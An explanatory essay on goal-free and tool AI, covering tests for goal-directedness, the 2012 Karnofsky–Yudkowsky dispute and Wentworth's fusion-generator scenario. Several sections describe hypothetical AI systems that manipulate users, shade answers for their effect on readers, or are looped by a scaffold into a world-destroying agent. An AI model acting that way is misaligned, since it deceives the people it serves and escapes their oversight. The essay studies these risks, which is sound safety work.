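# Goal-free AI systems and the harm their side effects can cause

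## What it means for an AI system to have no goals

A goal-free AI system computes its outputs without selecting them for their effects on the world. Weather models, spam filters and route planners are examples. A goal-directed system selects its outputs because of the outcomes it predicts they will cause. A chess program does this within the game when it picks a move because the move leads to a winning position.

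The difference matters in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because many of the field's oldest worries concern the pursuit of goals. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it reach the goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one of its reasons for wanting a formal theory of goal-directed systems. Some people conclude that an AI without goals would be safe. Others reply that it could still do great harm through the way people use it.

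### Training objective, system goal, user purpose

The word "goal" can mean different things, as the route planner in a phone illustrates. The planner has a map with an estimated travel time for each stretch of road. Given a start and a destination, it searches for the route with the shortest total time and displays it. Suppose the travel times come from a model that engineers trained on records of past trips. During training, a program compared the model's estimates with the real times and adjusted the model to reduce the error. The training objective is the quantity that the training process pushes up or down, which here is the error. For the language models behind chatbots, the objective in the first stage of training is how well they predict the next word of a text.

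A route-planning app gives the same route to two people with the same start and destination, even if one wants to reach the airport before check-in closes and the other is fleeing a burglary.

An AI system has a goal of its own if its computation steers towards some outcome, and training it on an objective does not guarantee that it has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Its human designer did the searching. Similarly, training searches through possible neural networks for one that scores well. The paper warns that this search can find a network that itself searches through plans, using an objective that may differ from the training objective. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

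A travel-time model with small errors may be just a good formula for travel times. A model that pursued small errors as a goal would have a reason to send drivers down roads where traffic is predictable, even if those roads are slow. Testing the two models on records of past trips would not reveal this difference, because no estimate can change a trip that is already over.

### Testing for a goal

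Any behaviour maximises some score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. If one point is awarded for its exact sequence of twitches and none for any other, the creature gets a perfect score. Calling a planner a maximiser therefore tells us nothing about it, and the theorems that link consistent choice with maximisation do not by themselves show that a system has goals. "Goal-free" is meaningful only as a claim about how the system selects its outputs.

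Kenton and colleagues test whether a system has goals by asking whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn this. A firm that sets prices for profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not trying to block the pipe.

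In one worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, which swaps the two figures, and lets the mouse learn the new odds over repeated trials. A mouse that is after cheese starts going left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right keeps going right.

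The same test works on the planner. Suppose a driver always takes whichever of two roads the app doesn't recommend. A system that aimed to get this driver to the airport early would recommend the slower road once it had learned of the habit. The planner still recommends the faster road, because its calculation doesn't include the driver's response. It plans by comparing the travel times of paths on a map, without predicting the effects of displaying each one. A system can therefore be very good at planning and still be goal-free in this sense.

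Awkwardly, a thermostat fails the test for being an agent on its own but passes when considered together with its designers. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew this would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues extend this reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions by their results. The finished system no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different system if actions had had different effects. A frozen system might still steer very competently towards an outcome under familiar conditions, so it would be odd to be reassured that it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues accept that, to detect goal-directed behaviour, one often has to consider the process that created a system as well as the system itself.

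Some philosophers doubt that there is an objective fact about whether a system has goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which is closely related to *Discovering Agents*, scores a system by how well the assumption that it is optimising a given quantity predicts its behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the example of a mouse seeking cheese and replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Determined pursuit and aimless wandering then look identical. They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

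Experiments on language models run into the same difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one of OpenAI's smaller models find its way across a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the model was in any sense pursuing the key. Arghal and colleagues argue for examining a model's internal workings as well, and note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

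This is not much of a practical problem for a route planner, because an engineer can read the selection rule in the code. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so calling one "goal-free" is a hypothesis about its internal workings that may be wrong.

### Tools, agents and oracles

Three further terms describe what a system is set up to do, which is a separate matter from how it selects its outputs.

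Tool AI works out information or plans and displays them, but leaves any action to a person. The *Tool AI* entry on the forum LessWrong attributes the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used Google Maps as an example. An agent, such as a self-driving car, chooses actions towards some end and carries them out itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

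*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. This definition limits how the system can act on the world, but not how it chooses its answers. One oracle might compute the most likely answer and print it, while another might choose answers for their effects. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relays two possibilities from Bostrom. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world so that questions about it are easier to answer. To do either, the oracle would need a goal, such as a high rate of correct answers over time, and it could pursue that goal through text alone.

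Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that every oracle must have a goal. As LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summarises the argument, an oracle could believe many things, few of them true, so some process must pick out the true ones, and that process has the goal of correct belief. This seems to conflate selecting for truth with selecting for effects, when the first need not involve the second. The planner also picks one path out of a great many, but its criterion concerns only the path and ignores the effects of showing it. The argument does establish that an oracle contains a powerful search, and showing that this search never extends to the consequences of answering takes further work.

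Tools can also become parts of agents through a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its output. (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any additional software that helps a model with a task, such as a calculator.) For example, a short program could request a route from the route planner, turn the steering wheel accordingly, read the car's new position and repeat the process. The car would then head for the airport and correct its course after a wrong turn. The planner and the program together would be an agent, even though the planner itself hasn't changed. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes the general method, which is to tell a good planning tool to keep proposing actions that make some outcome more likely, and to carry them out.

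### Three routes to harm

A system is misaligned if it steers towards outcomes that its designers and users do not want. The travel-time model would be misaligned if it sent drivers onto a slow but predictable motorway to keep its prediction errors small. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses a system to cause harm, as the burglar does when planning a getaway route.

A side effect is a consequence of using a system that neither its user nor its designer intended. For example, route planners give drivers the good routes they ask for, and the streets fill up as a result. In KSL's news report *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving*, the public works director of Fremont, California, complains that the apps do not distinguish between highways and streets that pass schools. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation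 services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from several commercial services. When every driver followed the recommendations, traffic used up to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. In Rome, heavy use of Bing Maps raised carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 9.1%.

The side effects are not always harmful. In Milan, full adoption of Google's or TomTom's routes cut emissions by 19 to 22%. In all three Italian cities, traffic moved towards highways and main roads, which is not what Fremont complained about. But no driver or engineer was trying to produce any of these results, good or bad.

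*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment by Google in ten large American cities. In each city, Google chose about 100 congested stretches of road and made its route planner penalize them on alternating days, so that it gave drivers other routes that took about as long. Fewer than 2% of trips changed, and speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2%. The engineers reduced a side effect by starting to select routes for their effect on traffic. The planner had been adding to congestion partly because neither its calculation nor the way Google had set it up accounted for the congestion it caused.

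*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), divides unintended harm a little differently, into mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes happen when an AI system does not know that its output will do damage, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The traffic case fits this second category. The paper adds that real cases often mix several areas of risk.

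### Two questions about safety

The question "Are goal-free systems safe?" can mean either whether having no goals removes one class of danger or whether it makes a system safe to deploy. For the route planner, the answer is yes to the first and no to the second. It cannot scheme to keep drivers on the road, because it does not steer towards any outcome, but it can still help a burglar or send drivers down a crowded street.

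People who appear to disagree about goal-free AI are often answering different questions. Someone who calls an oracle safe because it has no goals is talking about the system itself, while Gwern's remark that even a safe oracle or tool is open to misuse is about what people do with it, so the two claims are compatible. The same happens in arguments about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an Alignment Forum essay, grants that an AI that does what its user wants could destroy the world, but would still call the alignment a success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that many current techniques against misalignment plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably does what people ask will also obey people who ask for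 something terrible.

These definitions matter more in practice now that language models do more than answer questions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, each able to pursue a broadly stated objective, make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families behind the best-known chatbots, and 24 of the 30 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing use and ability of such agents among the main changes of the past year. Anyone who argues that a language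 model is safe because it only predicts text now has to say whether the argument covers the model alone or the model inside its scaffold.

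## The 2012 dispute over an AI that works like Google Maps

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why it did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer far more intelligent than people at everything that matters. It assumed that an AGI would reshape the world to maximise some quantity, and it wanted to find a quantity that would be safe to maximise.

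In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky called this approach extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He proposed building an AI modelled on Google Maps instead.

### The case for a tool

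A user who dislikes a Google Maps route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky argued that the software has no reason to trick anyone because it isn't trying to increase any quantity. He thought an AGI could work the same way, and he expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | From the data D, calculate which action A would make P as large as possible | The same |
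| Step 2 | Show the user A, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

Suppose P is the number of malaria cases prevented and D is everything ever published about malaria. Both programs might arrive at the same vaccination campaign. The agent would start ordering vaccine, while the tool would display the plan and stop.

Karnofsky claimed that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that wherever they can, they are free to write a version that displays its results instead of acting on them. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he considered it a category error to say that the tool wants something. He thought it might misread a question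 and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He distinguished the tool from the oracles that the institute had discussed, which he understood as agents locked in a box, with goals of their own.

Karnofsky had already heard several objections. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He argued that the idea of self-improving software had not led to many explosions in ability so far, and that a programmer could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. He also expected that any program able to improve itself this well would already be powerful enough to use as a tool.

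Another objection was that a program may need more information to score its options, and gathering information is a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it displays a proposal to collect some. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once experience had shown that this was safe.

The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about letting computers act unsupervised, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe goals. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not dispute the danger, and argued only that the institute's research would not reduce it.

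Much of this had come up the year before, in a phone call and a long email exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, took the institute's side. He pointed out how little code separates a tool from an agent. He imagined a short "master" program, a scaffold with a goal written into it, that repeatedly asks an oracle which packets of data to send over the internet in order to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends them. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened.

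Karnofsky agreed that his tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a loop like Tallinn's. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting" for a reasonable person. Tallinn asked what would happen if several groups had such systems, and suggested that each would be under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. By the end of the exchange, Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI.

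So Karnofsky claimed that a tool would add no dangers of its own to those that came from its users, not that it would be safe no matter who used it.

### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong on 12 June 2012, a month after Karnofsky's post appeared there. His reply examines a piece of pseudo-code that Karnofsky had written for Tallinn. In plain English, the program works like this:

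1. Work out what the user wants, and turn it into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed store of data.
3. Score the outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When there are no actions left, show the user the winner.

Karnofsky thought that existing people and computers could do every step except prediction. Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result.

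A user's wishes are hard to grasp because a short request leaves out most of what the person cares about. For example, someone who asks for a cheap cure doesn't mention that they want to survive the treatment.

Karnofsky expected researchers to model the world by working out how the human brain makes predictions and running the same method on better hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough, and gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. Twenty moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, but no one finds such short solutions just by thinking hard. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce software that finds them. A planner that outdid humanity on problems of every kind would have to do original research and write new programs for itself, rather than just apply a fixed formula to fixed data.

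The search is a problem because no computer can go through every possible action. Even a route planner does not check every route. Yudkowsky would have started with a standard method called A*, which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total of travel time so far, *g*, and estimated time remaining, *h*. If *h* is never too high, A* finds the fastest route. A quicker variant uses *g* + *w* × *h*, where *w* is greater than 1, so that it heads more directly for the destination. Its route may not be the fastest, but takes at most *w* times as long as the fastest. With *w* = 1.5 and a fastest possible trip of 40 minutes, a driver could get any route of up to 60 minutes, depending on the details of the search. A search through plans of every kind would have no such guarantee. The plan it selected would depend partly on the score and partly on which plans the program could easily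 generate.

Explaining the result can be just as hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted.

The two men continued to argue about explanation in the comments. Karnofsky suggested a tool version of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by pooling the predictions of a huge number of programs, and that nobody could tell how any of those programs represented the world. Karnofsky answered that good interfaces had repeatedly overcome this kind of problem in ordinary software, such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's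 contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 different algorithms, and said its predictions would be much harder to explain.

### The cheapest way to be rid of a disease

Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, to show how an obvious remedy, making the program prefer answers that its user can understand, could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there isn't one and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

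Whether a system would give this answer depends on how it scores answers. If it scores them by how closely the patient's beliefs match what then happens, the grim answer does very well, because believing it makes it true. An honest answer about a treatment that may or may not work would do worse, because it leaves the patient unsure of the outcome.

The designers could instead score how good the outcome is for the patient. Suicide would then score badly, but so would any truth that leads to a worse result. If a nervous patient would refuse a worthwhile operation after hearing the real risks, the best-scoring answer understates them. Scoring the patient's happiness is no better, because the best-scoring answer may then be whatever persuades the patient to take mood-altering drugs. A weighted sum of accuracy and benefit doesn't solve the problem either, because a lie would still score best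 if its benefit were large enough.

In all these versions, the system chooses its answer by predicting how the patient will react to it. Karnofsky's pseudo-code instead scores the possible treatments and describes the one with the highest score. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might well rank suicide first, since a dead patient has no disease and no medical bills. But it would only display that answer, and the patient would see that it had misunderstood and ask a better question. This is a real advantage of the tool design, because an agent that misread the request in the same way would kill the patient.

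But the advantage depends on a plain description, and the fourth part, which is supposed to provide it, is unexplained. Designers who want people to understand the answers will be tempted to measure how people respond. Once a program chooses its wording for the predicted effect on the reader, it is a goal-directed system that acts through text.

### Plans that nobody can assess

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written *Thinking inside the box*, found further problems with the list of plans. In *Tools versus agents*, he imagines asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. The list would be much longer than the two plans one might hope for, killing everyone and curing all diseases, from which people would sensibly choose the second. It might begin with killing everyone by plague, nuclear weapons and tiny robots, continue with many ways to lobotomise everyone, and never reach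 an acceptable plan. He grants that even this list would be useful, because people would see that the tool had misinterpreted the request and could correct it.

But people have to recognise the bad plans. An efficient plan to kill everyone would appear only as steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and people would rely on the tool's summary to know where the steps led. Armstrong called this ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". If designers count a summary as good when people in the future would agree with it, then a summary would count as good if the plan included rewiring people's brains to agree. People can't choose between summaries themselves, because they don't know what the plans are. They could train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong did not think this would be much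 of a safeguard.

Armstrong also argues that a tool's plans would have to be seductive. An agent could carry out a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the whole population. People following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first couple of deaths and stop. The plan would then fail, so a tool that ranked plans by their results would rank it low. The highest-ranked plans would be ones that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Armstrong concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

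This last argument depends on what the tool predicts. If it predicts what would happen if someone carried out every step, the murder plan keeps its high score and appears on the list, where everyone can see it. The ranking favours seductive plans only if the tool predicts what real people would do after seeing each plan. One commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point, that Karnofsky's tool reports the plans with the highest P and does not choose its list to raise P.

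However, it would be hard to avoid predicting human behavior altogether. A route is bad if it includes a turn that most drivers miss. An engineer who fixes this by predicting which turns drivers will miss has begun to model how people respond to the planner's output.

### Where the optimisation is

Several of these objections would apply to a system that optimises nothing. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be wrong without its users noticing, and a translation program can mistranslate a sentence. The winning Netflix entry only predicted ratings, but it was hard to explain. These examples show that people can't always check the answers a tool displays, which limits how much protection a human reviewer provides, but they don't show that the tool has a hidden goal.

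The objections about search do show that a planner's output is strongly selected for getting results, because the planner discards plans that would fail. This is true even if the planner has no stake in whether anyone uses the plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* describes why this might be dangerous. Someone who asks an oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer may expect about half of them to be reasonable, but most conceivable plans don't work, most that do work involve gaining power, and most ways of gaining power are bad for people. Nobody can check this claim by counting plans, but it seems plausible for a request as large as ending all suffering and implausible for a trip to the airport, where almost every workable route is harmless.

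Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in an online debate with Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI. They discussed whether an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Ngo thought it could, and cited the language model GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo underestimated how much different abilities have in common. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing the kind of reasoning they apply to stone axes and to other people, so skill at proving theorems might well carry over to manipulating humans. He thought GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorised shallow patterns.

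Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a commentary on the debate, concentrates on another of Ngo's proposals, a planner that takes any situation and any goal, real or imaginary, and outputs a plan. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be somewhat safer than an agent, but argued that its plans would be just as dangerous if someone described the real world to it as the imaginary situation. He thought the danger came from the structure of planning, not from some inner desire. Alexander illustrates this with a perfect text predictor. If someone asked it to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did next in our world, it would have to predict the superintelligence's actions correctly. Anyone who then connected the predictor's output to machinery would have built that superintelligence.

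This shows that a good planner already contains most of what an agent needs, but not that it will deceive its user. Deception would require the planner's search to cover the effects of its answer. Programmers could write that in, as in the disease example, or training could produce a network that does it without anyone intending it. Karnofsky's separation of calculating an answer from displaying it is a good defence against the programmers' mistake, because they can check that the display code does nothing else. It is a much weaker defence in a trained network, because nobody can tell where calculating ends and displaying begins.

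### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky came to a similar view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalled having guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about the institute's concerns, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought those concerns to a wide audience, he saw no AI researchers make that argument. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Deep learning made it seem extremely hard to understand how a system reached its results, and reinforcement learning made it seem that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that they would prove infeasible.

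The chatbots that came later looked rather like Karnofsky's tool. In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* put the question to LessWrong readers. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was being proved right in predicting that agents would win because they are more capable and worth more money. Another observed that language models had made it surprisingly easy to convey what a user wants. A 2017 story had described how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. This reader argued that by 2023 someone could nearly build a robot that would do it sensibly when asked in plain English.

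That counts against Yudkowsky on the first of his four parts, at least for everyday requests. He had expected that specialists would need to work out mathematically what it means to do what a user wants, but models learned much of this from human writing. Karnofsky did no better on the second part. In 2011 he had found it hard to imagine an AGI coming from trial and error, since this seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world, and he expected people to write the crucial algorithm themselves. But language models learned from text, and nobody wrote the method they use to predict it. Yudkowsky's pessimism about explanation has held up better than Karnofsky's hopes for good interfaces.

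Readers of the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum were just as divided. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than supporters of tool AI had expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another was sure that agents were coming, but promised to admit to being very wrong if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went or take long series of actions without a human.

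Systems started taking such series of actions in less than five years. In *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?*, Kell (2025) describes companies such as Capital One using agents, and reports good results at some firms and a need for patience. By late 2026, leading language models routinely work through long tasks on their own.

The tool view still has defenders. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls language models "prediction without steering" and argues that the parts of an agent that set goals and make plans are conventional, understandable code. That would be true of a route planner connected to a program that turns the wheel, but in most current agents the language model makes the plan and chooses the next step, while the surrounding code mostly carries out its requests. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, the method that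 made Karnofsky more doubtful about tools in 2016.

Karnofsky was right that the same system can often run either as a tool or as an agent. People use one language model to answer questions in a chat window and to operate a computer. But he wrongly expected them to use it only as a tool until they were very confident that it was safe to let it act. In a recent 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that some AI developers don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they are willing to accept them. According to Robert Wiblin, who wrote up the interview, Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but still gives roughly even odds that things will go well.

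## The fusion generator that could be turned into a bomb

Karnofsky's tool AI relies on its user to notice problems with a plan. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (johnswentworth, 2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a case in which nothing looks wrong.

He imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds it, finds that it powers his house, and posts the plans online. Soon people everywhere have cheap, clean electricity. He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information. With so many generators in use, somebody eventually works out how to do it, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

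The generator is imaginary, and fusion power is still at the stage of planned prototypes. In *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy*, Agnello, Brooks and colleagues (2026) see great potential for AI tools in fusion research. In *Approach to Fusion Safety*, Afify (2024) describes fusion as inherently safer than fission, the process used in today's nuclear power stations, because fusion involves no chain reaction, though a fusion plant would still have hazards to manage.

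One reader of Wentworth's post, SuperDaveWhite, objected that getting a design is only one of the obstacles to building a bomb, since the builder also has to obtain the materials and escape notice. Another, lsusr, discussed a truck driver who had copied an early atomic bomb from public sources but had no nuclear fuel for it. The driver said that only a nation-state could make the fuel. So the story has to assume a generator that removes these obstacles too. But the argument applies beyond fusion, to any useful design with a dangerous second use that is easy to reach and easy to overlook.

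### The argument

Wentworth's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once people have shared a piece of information, nobody can take it back.
2. Users do not know all the questions they would need to ask.
3. AI is most valuable on problems that people cannot fully understand.
4. So if a system is safe only when its users are careful, its safety fails where the system is most useful.

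The first premise is Wentworth's reply to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to actions that people can undo. He argues that nobody can undo the sharing of information, and that an AI that couldn't share any would be of little use. In his story, though, only one man has the design at first. It spreads out of control when he posts it, so a review before publication could still have helped if the reviewers had thought to ask the right question.

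He supports the second premise by arguing that people don't fully know what they want and can't work out all the consequences of a large change. The story illustrates this vividly but isn't evidence for it. It is also a slightly awkward illustration, because many people would ask about bombs as soon as they heard of a nuclear device in a garage. Any example that readers can follow will have this weakness, since nobody can write a story about a hazard that nobody would think of.

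The third premise holds for only some uses of AI. People who ask a language model to draft a letter or tidy a spreadsheet could have done the job themselves, and can usually tell whether the result is any good. The premise fits research and engineering much better, because people there want designs they could not have produced. Wentworth accepts that the problem disappears if GPT-N is too weak to design a generator. He thinks it is easy to come up with AI systems that are probably safe but can't do anything impressive.

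### Why the design comes without a warning

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Wentworth's post, explained how GPT-N, which only predicts text, could leave out the warning without any aim of hiding the danger.

Hobson first doubted that such a system would produce a working design. Existing texts about fusion generators either say that nobody has built a working one or were written by cranks and novelists, and a good predictor would produce more text like them. A commenter called Razied suggested that developers could get around this by labelling every training text with its year and subject, then asking the model for a peer-reviewed physics paper from 2040.

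Suppose this works, and any easy design for a fusion reactor also gives people a bomb. Hobson imagines that 99% of the people who invent such a reactor notice the problem and keep quiet, while 1% miss it and publish an article that begins "To make a fusion reactor". A perfectly accurate predictor that has to continue this opening will therefore write a careless inventor's article, which has no warning, because the inventors who could have given one didn't publish.

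After training chatbots to predict text, developers now train them further on what makes a good answer, so a present-day chatbot might well volunteer a warning. Shah and colleagues list one such kind of training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. But a request for a household generator doesn't seem harmful.

Trinley Goldenberg tried something similar with GPT-3 and posted the results under Wentworth's story. GPT-3 wrote a dialogue in which Stephen Hawking asks a friendly AI to help him build things. When the opening stated that the AI refuses dangerous requests, the AI in the dialogue agreed to help with a bridge and refused to help with a bomb. Without that statement, it offered blueprints for both. A rule like this works when someone asks for the dangerous thing explicitly, but the request in Wentworth's story is only for a generator.

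### Table saws and levers

Wentworth compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. This is usually good enough for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade would do to a hand. The hazards are much harder to see when an AI solves problems too complicated for people, and Wentworth compares its user to a two-year-old playing on top of the saw.

Some table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin. The designer deals with the hazard once, so the operator doesn't have to be careful every time. Wentworth wants AI designers to do the same. Their task is harder, because a saw's brake only has to detect skin, and nobody knows of a comparably simple sign that a design is dangerous.

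His other comparison is with an aeroplane in which the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident. With that layout, somebody will sometimes pull the wrong lever, so telling pilots to concentrate would not have addressed the cause. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem.

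The commenter TurnTrout accepted only part of this. TurnTrout objected that pilots made the mistake because the levers were close together as well as alike, and that it isn't clear how close the dangerous uses of an AI are to the ordinary ones. Wentworth then gave the example of a more complicated aeroplane, with many levers, switches and dials. Someone finds a combination that extends the flaps and writes it down for the other pilots. But the same combination also retracts the landing gear between four and five on Thursday afternoons if one other switch is in the wrong position. The person who wrote the instructions didn't notice this, and nobody could have tried every combination.

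This is closer to the generator, which also works as described in its instructions but has another effect that no one checked. It doesn't show how often a useful request leads to catastrophe rather than minor harm, which is what TurnTrout asked.

### How often people can afford to be careless

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on AI safety, at first thought Wentworth's post was stating the obvious, since nothing is guaranteed never to cause harm. A knife is a tool, for example, but nobody gives one to a baby. As Shah understood it, the usual argument for tool AI is that it would avoid one particular class of risks, because it wouldn't be optimising at all and so wouldn't optimise against people. He wasn't sure this argument succeeded, but he thought the generator example did not refute it. He wanted an argument about how likely the harm was and how bad it would be.

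Wentworth answered by comparing each attempt to handle a hazard to a roll of the dice. If designers deal with the hazard, they roll once, and if the roll comes out well, the system is safe from that hazard for good. If they leave it to users, every use of the system is another roll, and some will come out badly.

Shah found this clearer but too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and took more care. Programmers already use software to find their errors, and advanced AI could help people in the same way. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, the total number of accidents stays limited however long people use the system. He agreed that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought people could do some of it until then.

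Suppose, for illustration, that each use of a system carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. The expected number of disasters in a million uses is then 10. If the risk instead halves after every 100,000 uses, the first 100,000 produce one expected disaster, the next 100,000 produce half of one, and so on. The total for a million uses is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512, which is almost exactly 2. If the uses are independent and the expected number of disasters is *m*, the chance of having none is about *e*^−*m*, where *e* is roughly 2.718.

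| Risk per use | Number of uses | Expected disasters | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Starts at 1 in 100,000 and halves every 100,000 uses | 1,000,000 | 2 | 14% |
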